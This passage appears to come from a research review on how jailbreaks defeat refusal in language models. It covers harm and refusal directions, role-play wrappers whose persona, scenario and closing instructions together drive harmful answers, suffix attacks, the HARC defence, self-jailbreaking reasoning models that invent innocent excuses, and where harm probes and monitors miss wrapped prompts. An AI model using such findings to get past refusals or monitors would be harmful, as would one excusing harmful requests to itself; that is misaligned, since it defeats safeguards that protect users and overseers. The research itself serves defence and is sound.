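Besides reading harm and refusal at different tokens, researchers can separate them by choosing prompts so that one of the two stays the same. *AdaSteer* (2025), a defence that steers a model's activations, does this at the last token. According to *PatchBench* (2026), AdaSteer's rejection direction is the difference between harmful prompts that the model refuses and harmful prompts that it answers. Its harmfulness direction is the difference between harmful and harmless prompts that the model answers.

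The defence steers the model towards compliance by an amount that depends on the prompt's position along the harmfulness direction. On Llama-3.1, it steered harmless prompts more strongly than jailbreaks, so the two groups had different average positions. Some difference between them therefore remains at the last token even with refusal held fixed. However, if many of the answered harmful prompts used to derive the direction were jailbreaks, the direction may partly detect jailbreak format.

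Yeo and colleagues separated the harm and refusal signals using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, they identified the features that most influenced refusal for each of seven categories of harmful request. They treated the features shared by all seven categories as refusal features and the rest as harm features. Suppressing the harm features roughly halved the activity of the refusal features in both models, so refusal seems to depend partly on the harm features.

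They then studied harmful requests reworded to look harmless. GPT-4o turned each one back into an openly harmful request, and they kept only the cases where the model refused that version. This setup closely matches the definition of a successful jailbreak and also gave them failed jailbreaks for comparison. The table shows how much less active each kind of feature was on the disguised version than on the openly harmful one.

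| Model | Outcome | Fall in harm features | Fall in refusal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | jailbreak succeeded | 10% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | jailbreak failed | 5% | 10% |
| Gemma-2-2B | jailbreak succeeded | 49% | 73% |
| Gemma-2-2B | jailbreak failed | 30% | 18% |

In Llama, successful jailbreaks mainly reduced the refusal features. In Gemma, they greatly reduced both the refusal and harm features, although most of the drop in the harm features came from the template tokens at the end of the prompt. In both models, the drop in refusal features distinguished successful jailbreaks from failed ones better than the drop in harm features did.

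These harm features probably represent only part of the harm signal. At each layer, Yeo and colleagues first selected the ten features closest to the refusal direction, so they would have missed any harm feature unrelated to refusal. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) notes that methods for selecting active features can also miss safety features that a jailbreak has switched off.

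Yeo and colleagues also tested suffixes that present the request as fiction or satire. These reduced the refusal features by 72% on Gemma and 35% on Llama. In a Gemma example, once a framing word had suppressed the refusal features, suppressing the harm features had little further effect. The word seems to weaken the link between harm and refusal.

### Results by attack family

The next table combines these measurements. Zhao and colleagues average their scores over all layers, while Chua and colleagues take theirs from layer 27 on Llama and layer 24 on Qwen. Both groups measure harm at the last instruction token and refusal at the last prompt token. Yeo and colleagues report changes in features, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

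| Attack family | Harm signal | Refusal signal | Study | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes | positive in 91% to 100% of successes | generally negative | Zhao and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B |
| Persona and other templates | positive in all successes on Llama, 53.5% on Qwen2 | generally negative | Zhao and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B |
| Persona (DAN) | high | low | Chua and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B |
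| Persona (DAN) | moderate to high | moderate to high | Chua and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B |
| Persuasive rewriting | positive in 41.6% to 75.0% of successes | generally negative | Zhao and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B |
| PAIR | below harmless prompts | raised | Chua and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B |
| PAIR | conflicting descriptions | moderate to high | Chua and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B |
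| Rewording to look harmless | falls by 10% | falls by 40% | Yeo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Rewording to look harmless | falls by 49% | falls by 73% | Yeo and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B |
| Code obfuscation | close to harmless prompts | close to harmless prompts | Chua and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B |

Several of these results agree with the studies that report a general fall in the harm signal. He and colleagues' probes classed another code attack as safe at every layer of Llama-2-7B, which fits the low readings for CodeAttack. The probes also classed PAIR prompts as harmful in the final layers. These probes read the last token, where Chua and colleagues found a raised refusal signal for PAIR, so the two studies may have detected the same signal. The persona results resemble those of Ball and colleagues, who found that an evil persona succeeded on nearly all requests with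 Qwen1.5 14B but lowered the harm signal relatively little.

The studies differ most clearly on optimised suffixes. Ball and colleagues found a lower harm reading for every type of jailbreak on Vicuna 13B, including GCG, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that nearly all successful GCG prompts kept a positive harm score. Both findings can be true, because a score can fall a long way and still be positive, and some of the fall Ball and colleagues measured may reflect lost refusal.

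The studies still disagree about why jailbreaks work. Ball and colleagues see the lower harm signal as a central mechanism, but the results for suffixes and personas suggest that, at least on the Llama models, an attack can succeed while the prompt's representation stays on the harmful side. Researchers could find out how much of the drop in the harm signal comes from refusal by measuring the same GCG prompts and their plain versions at both tokens, in the models that Ball and colleagues used.

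## Controlled experiments on how recognised harm fails to cause refusal

To test why a jailbreak works, an experiment can keep the request fixed and change one part of the wrapper, or keep the whole prompt fixed and change the model's activations. Comparing different prompts can't settle the question, because the request, the wrapper and the outcome usually vary together. Chowdhury and colleagues used both kinds of experiment in their study of role-play.

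### Role-play with matched requests

They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, another safety benchmark. They put each request and its harmless partner into the same four role-play wrappers, in which the model is a threat analyst writing for an academic audience, a military intelligence officer, a security tester who simulates attacks, or a historian of security breaches. The request sits in the same place each time, so the two prompts in a pair differ only in the request. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B.

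For each model, benchmark and wrapper, they kept the pairs in which the model refused the harmful request without the wrapper. They split these into reversed refusals, where the wrapper removed the refusal, and retained refusals, where the model still refused. These groups correspond roughly to successful and failed jailbreaks. On Qwen3, limiting the reversed group to harmful answers changed the results by only about 0.001.

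The study's two scores apply $\rho$, which measures how much of the plain harmful-benign contrast $r$ survives in the wrapped contrast $\delta$, at two places in the prompt. Harmfulness retention (HR) uses the average activation over the tokens of the request. Refusal transfer (RT) uses the average over the template tokens that introduce the answer:

$$\mathrm{HR}=\frac{\langle\delta_{\text{request}},\,r_{\text{request}}\rangle}{\|r_{\text{request}}\|^2}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{RT}=\frac{\langle\delta_{\text{start}},\,r_{\text{start}}\rangle}{\|r_{\text{start}}\|^2}$$

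An HR of 0.8 means that wrapped prompts keep 80% of the plain contrast along its original direction. The table gives averages over the last quarter of each model's layers and over the wrappers with enough cases to score.

| Benchmark | Model | HR, reversed | HR, retained | RT, reversed | RT, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.803 | 0.834 | 0.141 | 0.297 |
| AdvBench | Gemma-2-9B | 0.802 | 0.739 | 0.114 | 0.263 |
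| AdvBench | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.746 | 0.735 | 0.094 | 0.303 |
| AdvBench | Qwen3-14B | 0.756 | none | 0.067 | none |
| HarmBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.851 | 0.853 | 0.253 | 0.403 |
| HarmBench | Gemma-2-9B | 0.827 | 0.766 | 0.165 | 0.349 |
| HarmBench | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.794 | 0.756 | 0.180 | 0.358 |
| HarmBench | Qwen3-14B | 0.876 | none | 0.091 | none |

(Qwen3 has no retained group because it refused none of the wrapped requests.)

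At the request, at least three quarters of the contrast survives, and about as much survives when an attempt reverses the refusal as when it doesn't. A weaker harm signal at the request therefore doesn't explain which attempts succeed. At the start of the answer, most of the contrast is gone, and less of it remains when the attempt has reversed the refusal. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern safety-relay attenuation. The relay is a proposed link that carries information about harm to the point where the model refuses.

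The contrast at the start of the answer mostly shrinks, but it also changes direction. For reversed refusals on AdvBench, its length is 17% to 29% of the plain contrast's, and its cosine with the plain contrast is between 0.29 and 0.53. At the request, the contrast keeps 88% to 99% of its length, with a cosine of about 0.8.

Part of the difference between the two scores follows from the architecture, because instructions that come after the request can't affect the request's own activations. The persona and most of the scenario come before the request, so they could have weakened the contrast in those activations, but they mostly didn't.

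A low RT in reversed refusals may also partly reflect the lost refusal, since the plain contrast compares a refused request with an answered one. Retained refusals avoid this problem because the model still refuses the harmful request. Yet their RT is only 0.26 to 0.40, so more than three quarters of the fall from 1 seen in reversed refusals also occurs when the jailbreak fails. Role-play greatly weakens the contrast at the start of the answer in both groups, and a model can still refuse with about a third of it left. When the jailbreak succeeds, the contrast drops further, but by a smaller amount.

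Some retained groups contain only a few pairs, which could have created the gap in RT. To check this, Chowdhury and colleagues measured both groups against the same plain contrast, taken from separate requests, and left out wrappers with fewer than 20 retained refusals. RT was still 0.22 to 0.45 higher for retained refusals. The missing system message in the role-play prompts can't explain the whole pattern, because the pattern also appears in Gemma, whose template doesn't accept system messages.

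The same pattern appeared in a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, with the security-tester wrapper. The wrapper raised the rate of harmful answers from 2.5% to 34.2%. Averaged over all layers, HR was 0.741 for successful attempts and 0.784 for failed ones, while RT was 0.067 for successful attempts and 0.174 for failed ones.

### Persona, scenario and closing instructions

Chowdhury and colleagues tested which parts of a wrapper matter by dividing each one into a persona, a scenario around the request, and closing instructions that set the task, the rules and the form of the answer. (They call the closing instructions a suffix, but unlike an optimised suffix, these are ordinary sentences.) They tested all eight combinations of these parts on 457 pairs, keeping the system-message setting the same. The table shows averages over Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, both benchmarks and all four wrappers.

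| Parts around the harmful request | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

No part of the role-play wrapper has much effect alone. Adding the persona to a plain request raises the rate of harmful answers by only 3.8 percentage points. Without the persona, the scenario and closing instructions together raise the rate to 65.8%. The system-message setting never changed, so the wrapper text must cause most of the drop in refusals.

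The interaction measures how much more the scenario adds when the closing instructions are present. Writing $H$ for the rate of harmful answers, $S$ for the scenario and $U$ for the closing instructions, it is

$$\big[H(SU)-H(U)\big]-\big[H(S)-H(\text{none})\big]$$

In the table, the scenario adds 39.4 points to a request with closing instructions and 5.4 to a plain one, so the interaction is the difference, 34.0 points. The interaction was 35.0 points (95% interval 32.9 to 37.0) with Qwen3 included. When the prompt already had a persona, the interaction was −9.2 points, so the scenario and closing instructions no longer strengthened each other. A persona and one other part already produce many harmful answers, which leaves less room for a combined effect.

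These intervals assume that the judge model labelled the answers correctly, but it marked 9,302 of 58,496 labels as uncertain. If all the uncertain labels and all the "other" labels were wrong in the least favourable way, either interaction could change sign. Even then, adding the scenario to the closing instructions, or the closing instructions to the scenario, would increase harmful answers.

The experiment shows that these pieces of text cause harmful answers in combination, but it doesn't show what they do inside the model. The pieces are whole blocks of text that differ in length and content, so the results don't isolate the effect of a persona or scenario itself.

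### Restoring refusal

A weak contrast at the start of the answer might cause the model to comply, or it might just reflect a decision to comply. To see whether activations at these tokens affect the outcome, Chowdhury and colleagues left the wrapped harmful prompts unchanged and added the missing contrast at one layer, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(r_{\text{start}}-\delta_{\text{start}})$$

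At the best settings, this repair made Llama refuse every request that it had refused until role-play made it comply, with all four wrappers on both benchmarks. Gemma refused between 75.7% and 100% of these requests, depending on the wrapper and benchmark, and Qwen2.5 refused between 71.1% and 100%. Qwen3's refusal rate rose by 99.2 percentage points with the security-tester wrapper on AdvBench but by only 0.2 points with the military one.

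They also tried the opposite edit on plain harmful prompts, subtracting the component along the plain contrast. At the best settings, Llama and Qwen2.5 stopped refusing 89% to 97% of the requests, and Gemma stopped refusing 56% to 76%.

These results are exploratory because the directions were tested on the same requests they were derived from, and the percentages come from the most effective layer and strength for each wrapper. For Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, the best repairs added 1.5 to 3 times the missing contrast, which is more than was needed to restore it. The best subtractions removed two to three times the component, which reverses it.

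The repair shows that activations just before the answer can control refusal while the prompt stays the same, but not that the model complied because information about harm failed to reach that point. The added vector partly represents the difference between refusing and answering, and Arditi and colleagues had already shown that adding a refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests. The repair was tested only on harmful prompts, so the experiment can't show whether the edit restores a judgement about harm or just causes refusal.

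### Side effects on harmless requests

A later experiment included harmless requests. Chowdhury and colleagues took the average activation of harmful prompts without the scenario, subtracted the average with it, and added the resulting direction to the activations of prompts that contained the scenario and closing instructions. They built the direction from one set of requests and tested it on 258 other pairs, though earlier analyses had used at least 230 of these. The table gives averages over two wrappers and two layers per model.

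| Model | Change in harmful answers to harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 points | 0.4% → 33.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 points | 1.2% → 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 points | 0.0% → 13.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 points | 0.0% → 0.3% |

Across the four models, the more the edit reduced harmful answers, the more harmless requests the model refused, so much of the edit's effect looks like a general push towards refusal. The two layers in Llama show the same trade-off. At layer 12, the edit reduced harmful answers by 25 to 31 points, depending on the wrapper, and raised refusals of harmless requests by about 1 point. At layer 13, it reduced harmful answers by 71 to 91 points but raised refusals of harmless requests by 66 to 67 points.

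Steering meant to make a model safer can also make it less safe. At one layer of Gemma, an edit designed to undo the effect of the closing instructions raised the share of harmful answers under the military wrapper from 65.9% to 77.1%.

### Swapping the outputs of attention heads

Adding an average direction changes the model's activations in the same way for every request. To make a change specific to each request, Chowdhury and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on the same request twice, with and without the scenario, keeping the closing instructions in both. They then copied the outputs of three attention heads in layer 15 from the run without the scenario into the run with it, at the template tokens before the answer. This reduced harmful answers by 56.2 points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6) and increased refusals by 62.8 points.

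Refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.4 points, which is weaker evidence of precision than it seems because each harmless request receives head outputs from its own run without the scenario. The model usually answered the request in that run, so the swap is unlikely to cause refusal. The answers to harmless requests were also poor to begin with. Only 14.3% were useful, and 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant.

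The swap shows that these heads have a strong influence in this setting, but they don't account for the scenario's whole effect. Copying their outputs the other way, into prompts without the scenario, increased harmful answers by only 20.5 points. A swap can also have the opposite of its intended effect. Copying the outputs of one group of three randomly chosen heads in the same layer from the run without the scenario raised harmful answers by 16.3 points.

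Chowdhury and colleagues then tested whether the three heads respond to being told to carry out an activity rather than analyse it. On 32 requests, Llama refused every version that asked it to carry out the activity and gave harmful answers to between 53.1% and 81.2% of the analysis versions. Copying the head outputs from the carry-out prompts to the analysis prompts reduced the rate of harmful answers by 44 to 59 percentage points. But copying them between two differently worded analysis prompts also changed the rate, lowering it by 12.5 points in one test and raising it by 25.0 in another, so the heads seem to be sensitive to wording in general.

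Chowdhury and colleagues also looked for later parts of the model that pass the effect on. Restoring the suspected parts weakened the effect no more than restoring similar parts nearby, so the experiment didn't identify a route. They acknowledge that it remains unknown whether the heads work through the contrast that RT measures. The relay is so far a description of where the contrast is strong and weak, and no one has traced a mechanism behind it.

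### How an optimised suffix draws attention away

Information about harm can get lost between the request and the answer if later tokens stop attending to the request. Arditi and colleagues found signs of this in Qwen 1.8B. They took 128 harmful instructions that the model refused and ran each one unchanged, with one optimised suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They then measured the cosine similarity between the activation at the last prompt token and the refusal direction.

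The cosine was high for the unchanged instructions and stayed high with random suffixes. With the optimised suffix, it dropped to about the level of harmless instructions. The random suffixes show that not just any extra text of that length would have caused the drop.

Next, they identified the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on plain harmful prompts. When the optimised suffix was added, these heads contributed far less, and at the last token they attended mainly to the suffix instead of the instruction.

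Because the suffix comes after the request, any harm signal at the request's own tokens is exactly as strong as in the plain prompt. But whether the model takes the harm into account when it answers depends on how much of that signal reaches later tokens. Some of it did in the models that Zhao and colleagues studied, since nearly all successful suffix prompts kept a positive harm score at the last instruction token, which falls inside the suffix.

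Arditi and colleagues changed the prompt and observed the attention heads, but didn't intervene on them. Their experiment therefore shows that the suffix causes both the shift in attention and the weaker refusal signal, but not that the shift in attention causes the weaker signal or the harmful answer. To test that, they would have had to force the heads to attend to the instruction again and see whether refusal came back. They also didn't try the optimised suffix on harmless instructions, so some of the fall in the refusal signal could be a change that the suffix causes whether or not the instruction is harmful.

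They describe the analysis as limited to one model and one suffix. It may not generalise, since He and colleagues found that GCG suffixes left the main refusal head in Llama-2-7B almost unchanged. Optimised suffixes may therefore overcome refusal in different ways in different models.

### Training the harm and refusal signals to rise together

If jailbreaks succeed because harm and refusal come apart, training a model to activate both together should make it harder to jailbreak. This is the idea behind HARC, which Chua and colleagues tested on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For a harmful prompt, the training penalises the model if the activation's cosine with the harm direction at the last instruction token, or with the refusal direction at the last prompt token, is below a margin $m$. For a harmless prompt, it penalises any positive cosine:

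$$L_{\text{harmful}}=\max(0,\;m-\cos_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\;m-\cos_{\text{ref}})$$

$$L_{\text{harmless}}=\max(0,\;\cos_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\;\cos_{\text{ref}})$$

The same penalties apply to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the answer, using directions computed from answers. Two more loss terms train the model to refuse harmful prompts and to keep its word predictions on harmless prompts close to those of the original model. Training updates a small set of added weights and, every 200 steps, recalculates the directions.

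Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling ties the two signals together less directly than its name suggests. Its formula adds independent penalties for the two cosines. The model learns to raise both cosines on the harmful prompts in its training data, but the formula does not force it to refuse whenever an attack leaves only the harm signal active.

Chua and colleagues tested the models with four attacks on JailbreakBench, using GPT-4o to judge the answers. They also measured how often the models refused acceptable requests from XSTest and CoCoNot, and how well the models did on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming, instruction following and conversation.

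| Measure | Llama, original | Llama, HARC | Qwen, original | Qwen, HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR success | 47.0% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 14.0% |
| Persuasive rewriting success | 65.5% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 4.0% |
| DeepInception success | 24.5% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| CodeAttack success | 35.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 34.0% |
| Average attack success | 43.0% | 9.2% | 63.2% | 13.3% |
| Refusals on XSTest | 10.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 2.6% |
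| Refusals on CoCoNot | 7.4% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| Average capability score | 66.8 | 67.0 | 71.4 | 71.7 |

Average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama and 4.75 on Qwen. The models lost almost no capability and refused unnecessarily less often on three of the four measures. Some other defences blocked more attacks but refused far more acceptable requests. RepBend, for example, reduced attack success on Qwen to 1.9%, but the model then refused every acceptable request in both benchmarks.

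It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from linking harm and refusal, because HARC also has the term that preserves the model's behaviour on harmless prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, with refusals as the target answers and without that term, already cut average attack success to 15.7% on Llama and 25.7% on Qwen, but it increased refusals on XSTest to 23.9% and 33.9%. HARC did better on both measures, but the link, the term or both could explain the difference.

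Training on the prompt alone or the answer alone reduced attack success about as much as training on both, so the results give little support to the claim that a defence has to detect the harm signal in both places. Training on both did lead to fewer unnecessary refusals.

After HARC training, the activations of DAN and PAIR prompts moved towards those of plain harmful prompts, but CodeAttack prompts stayed near harmless ones. Chua and colleagues explain this by saying that the training has almost no effect on activations nearly perpendicular to the two directions. The formula for the gradient of a cosine points the other way. For an activation $h$ at angle $\theta$ to the direction $v$,

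$$\big\|\nabla_h \cos(h,v)\big\|=\frac{\sin\theta}{\|h\|}$$

For activations of a given length, this is largest when the two are perpendicular. A more likely explanation is that training on other harmful prompts didn't carry over to requests hidden in code. But HARC reduced CodeAttack's success rate on the much larger Llama-3.1-70B from 68.8% to 24.2%, so the result may also depend on how well a model recognises such requests.

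HARC shows that this training package makes models refuse more jailbreaks, but it doesn't establish that the original models complied because they lacked a link between harm and refusal. Training a model to refuse could produce the same changes in its activations. Chua and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to defeat HARC, but they found that someone with access to the weights could undo the training by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples.

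### Reasoning models that lower their own sense of harm

A model can also weaken its harm signal without an attacker. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) found that models that write out their reasoning before answering often invented an innocent explanation for a harmful request after being trained on mathematics or programming. Asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nothing in the prompt suggested this.

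Across models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the original chat models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 plain harmful prompts, while the reasoning models built from them gave harmful answers to between 60% and 95%. Depending on the model, 20% to 60% of these harmful answers followed reasoning that contained at least one such excuse.

Yong and Bach looked more closely at s1.1-7B, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-7B. They computed one direction for compliance and another for perceived harmfulness, using Qwen's answers under opposing system messages. For the harmfulness direction, they used answers that label a request safe or unsafe and averaged over the answer tokens. This direction therefore differs from the harm directions that other researchers measured in the prompt, and it may partly represent the act of calling something unsafe.

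They then examined 102 hand-checked cases of self-jailbreaking. Whenever the model wrote an excuse, they had it rewrite that sentence until it contained no excuse. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so any difference had to come from the sentence. The excuses lowered the perceived-harmfulness score by 2.9 on average and raised the compliance score by 3.1. The replacements changed perceived harmfulness by 0.1 and compliance by −0.2.

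This is good evidence that the model's own sentence changes both readings. The change may partly reflect what the sentence says, since a student researching extremism is less alarming than an extremist. The evidence doesn't establish that the lower harm reading leads to the harmful answer, because compliance rises at the same time.

Yong and Bach tested the harm reading separately by adding the perceived-harmfulness direction immediately after the excuse. The more strongly they added it, the more often the model refused. This shows that the direction can restore refusal after the model has generated a justification for complying. But the experiment, like the repair of role-play prompts, used only harmful requests, so a direction that makes a model refuse everything would give the same result.

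The models could still recognise harm. When asked whether a request was safe, they correctly called 95% to 99% of the harmful requests unsafe. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, they also noted in their reasoning that the request was harmful or illegal. However, the safety question came directly after the request, so it didn't test how the models judged the request after making an excuse.

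Training on mathematics had also made s1.1-7B more inclined to comply before it wrote any reasoning or excuses. At the last token of the prompt, its score on the compliance direction was strongly positive, while the original Qwen model's was strongly negative.

A further experiment suggests that this inclination matters a great deal. When Yong and Bach added as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the model's 1,000 training examples and retrained it, it refused more than 95% of the harmful requests, with no loss in reasoning ability. Its compliance score fell, but about 37% of its safe answers still followed reasoning that contained an excuse, so inventing an innocent explanation doesn't by itself make a model answer a harmful request.

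## How harm detectors perform on jailbreaks

A monitor has to score harmful prompts above harmless ones, even when a request comes in a jailbreak template that wasn't used to build the monitor. It doesn't have to explain why a model complies. Doda ran the most direct test of this scoring, giving each probe the same requests with and without jailbreak templates.

He used SafeSwitch's probe for Llama-3.1-8B and trained similar ones for Mistral-7B and OLMo3-7B. All three were trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts. The table shows how often each probe flagged harm at the last prompt token.

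| Prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Harmful requests in templates | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Out of 900 wrapped prompts, the probes missed 250 on Llama, 118 on Mistral and 328 on OLMo3. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also cause more false alarms, which are already frequent.

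Doda didn't sort the prompts by how the models answered, so the table doesn't give a separate detection rate for successful jailbreaks. The models may have refused many of the prompts that the probe missed. But the detection rate for successful jailbreaks could also be lower than the table suggests. If activations at the last prompt token mostly reflect refusal, as Zhao and colleagues argue, a probe at that token is most likely to miss the prompts that the model is about to answer.

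Doda attributes the drop to the templates because the same probes caught nearly all plain harmful requests from two other benchmarks. Other probes have missed most plain harmful requests when tested on different benchmarks. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last token's activation in seven models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless examples came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from one of two datasets. On new prompts from the same sources, accuracy was at least 98.8%. But the classifiers caught at most 43.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 30.5% of those in HarmBench, and the worst caught almost none.

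Phrasing is a likely reason, because one of the harmful datasets, ForbiddenQuestions, consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A classifier could therefore learn to treat questions as harmful. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Classifiers on three models wrongly flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. After GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, the classifiers correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. A detector's performance on jailbreaks therefore depends on its training prompts as well as on the attack.

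### What the probe can read

Doda's probes reduce each activation to 64 numbers before classifying it, which might discard the signal needed to classify wrapped prompts. To test this, he increased the number in steps to 1,024. Detection of wrapped requests rose from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama and fell from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo3. On Mistral it peaked at 91.9% with a width of 512, then dropped to 87.6%, close to where it had started. A wider probe can keep more information, but it doesn't learn from plain prompts which information matters in a template.

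He then looked at where the missed jailbreaks lie. The 64 numbers are weighted sums of the activation's components, so the probe responds only to changes within a 64-dimensional part of the activation space. For any direction $d$, he calculated how much of its squared length lies in that part:

$$E_W(d)=\frac{\|\Pi_W d\|^2}{\|d\|^2}$$

$\Pi_W$ projects a vector onto the subspace the probe uses. The next table gives this share for three differences between group averages at the last prompt token.

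| Difference between averages | Llama | Mistral | OLMo3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful minus plain harmless | 9.0% | 12.3% | 12.6% |
| Missed jailbreaks minus plain harmless | 3.5% | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| Caught jailbreaks minus missed jailbreaks | 4.0% | 5.5% | 4.5% |

Measured by squared length, 96% to 98% of the direction that distinguishes missed jailbreaks from plain harmless prompts lies outside the part of the space the probe reads. This large share does not by itself explain the misses, because 87% to 91% of the ordinary harm contrast also lies outside, and the probe still detects about 95% of plain harmful requests. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction would have about 1.6% of its squared length inside the part the probe reads. The ordinary contrast has six to eight times that share inside, and the missed-jailbreak direction has roughly twice that share.

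The missed-jailbreak direction also mixes harm with format, because it comes from comparing harmful prompts wrapped in a jailbreak template with plain harmless ones. A good harm probe should ignore whatever the template adds, so a low share may partly mean the probe is working as intended.

The difference between caught and missed jailbreaks has a cosine of 0.32 to 0.39 with the ordinary harm contrast. Within the part that the probe uses, the cosine is 0.68 to 0.78. Doda concludes that the probe catches jailbreaks that keep a projection on the ordinary contrast and misses those that the wrapper has moved away from it.

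This description of how the probe sorts prompts is plausible but partly circular. The probe itself divided the jailbreaks into caught and missed, so the two groups must differ in something it detects, and it was trained to detect the ordinary contrast. The result also can't establish that the wrapper moved the missed prompts, because some of their requests may have had a weak projection even in plain form.

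### Reading every token

Doda next applied the same probes at every token of the missed prompts. He could find the original request word for word in only 35% to 55% of them, depending on the model (87 prompts on Llama, 65 on Mistral and 127 on OLMo3). In all of these, the score passed the threshold somewhere in the request. The highest score within the request averaged 0.998 on Llama and Mistral and 0.946 on OLMo3. By the last prompt token, the average score had fallen to between 0.12 and 0.17. Plain harmful prompts also scored high at the request, but they still averaged at least 0.89 at the last token.

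Scores for harmless XSTest prompts follow almost the same pattern as scores for jailbreaks. On Llama, the XSTest prompts' highest score at any token also averaged 0.998, and their score at the last token averaged 0.229. The pattern therefore doesn't show that the model represents harm at the request and no longer does by the last token. A detector based on the highest score would catch every jailbreak on all three models, but it would also flag every XSTest prompt.

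The probes were trained on the last token of each prompt, so a high score at other tokens may not indicate harm. Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play experiments are better evidence that harm can still be detected at the request's tokens, because they compare each harmful request with a matched harmless one in the same wrapper.

A single high score means little, but the way activations change over the whole prompt might still be informative. To use this, Doda built a trajectory model. It first reduces the activation at each token of the user's text to 64 numbers using principal component analysis. It then compares the sequence with two hidden Markov models, which are statistical models of sequences that switch between a few unobserved states, each with its own typical values. One learned from plain harmful prompts and the other from plain harmless ones, with two states each. For a prompt of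 $T$ tokens with reduced activations $z_{1:T}$, the score is

$$s(z_{1:T})=\frac{1}{T}\big[\log p_{\text{harmful}}(z_{1:T})-\log p_{\text{harmless}}(z_{1:T})\big]$$

A high score means that the sequence fits the harmful model better. Doda set the threshold using only the plain training prompts.

| Model | Wrapped requests caught | Caught among those the probe missed | XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
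| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.1% | 236 of 250 | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.0% | 106 of 118 | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 97.0% | 310 of 328 | 6.0% |

The trajectory model caught more jailbreaks than the probe and flagged fewer than half as many XSTest prompts. But it may be detecting templates instead of harm. Its 64 numbers capture 11.5% to 33.7% of the missed-jailbreak direction, far more than the probe does, and that direction includes the effects of the format. XSTest can't show whether this is happening because its prompts aren't wrapped in templates.

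Prompt length is another possible cue. The score's correlation with length ranged from −0.03 to 0.48 within the jailbreaks and within XSTest, so length alone doesn't determine the score. But these correlations don't show whether the difference in length between the two sets helps to separate them. Doda recommends tests that control for length, and he presents the trajectory model as a way to diagnose the probe's failures, not as a finished detector.

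### Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3

Zhao and colleagues tested their monitor, Latent Guard, only on successful jailbreaks. They computed its two averages from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, none of them jailbreaks. They compared the monitor with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. The table shows the share of these jailbreaks that each one flagged.

| Attack | Monitor | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
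|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes | Latent Guard | 100.0% | 91.0% | 100.0% |
| Optimised suffixes | Llama Guard 3 | 100.0% | 99.2% | 97.8% |
| Persuasive rewriting | Latent Guard | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Persuasive rewriting | Llama Guard 3 | 0.0% | 6.8% | 17.8% |
| Templates | Latent Guard | 100.0% | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Templates | Llama Guard 3 | 76.0% | 50.0% | 91.4% |

(Llama Guard's results vary between columns because different prompts succeeded against each model.)

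Latent Guard does better in six of the nine comparisons. Its largest gains are on persuasion prompts, though it still misses between 25% and 58% of them. Some of those misses may be reasonable, since the rewritten requests may really be milder.

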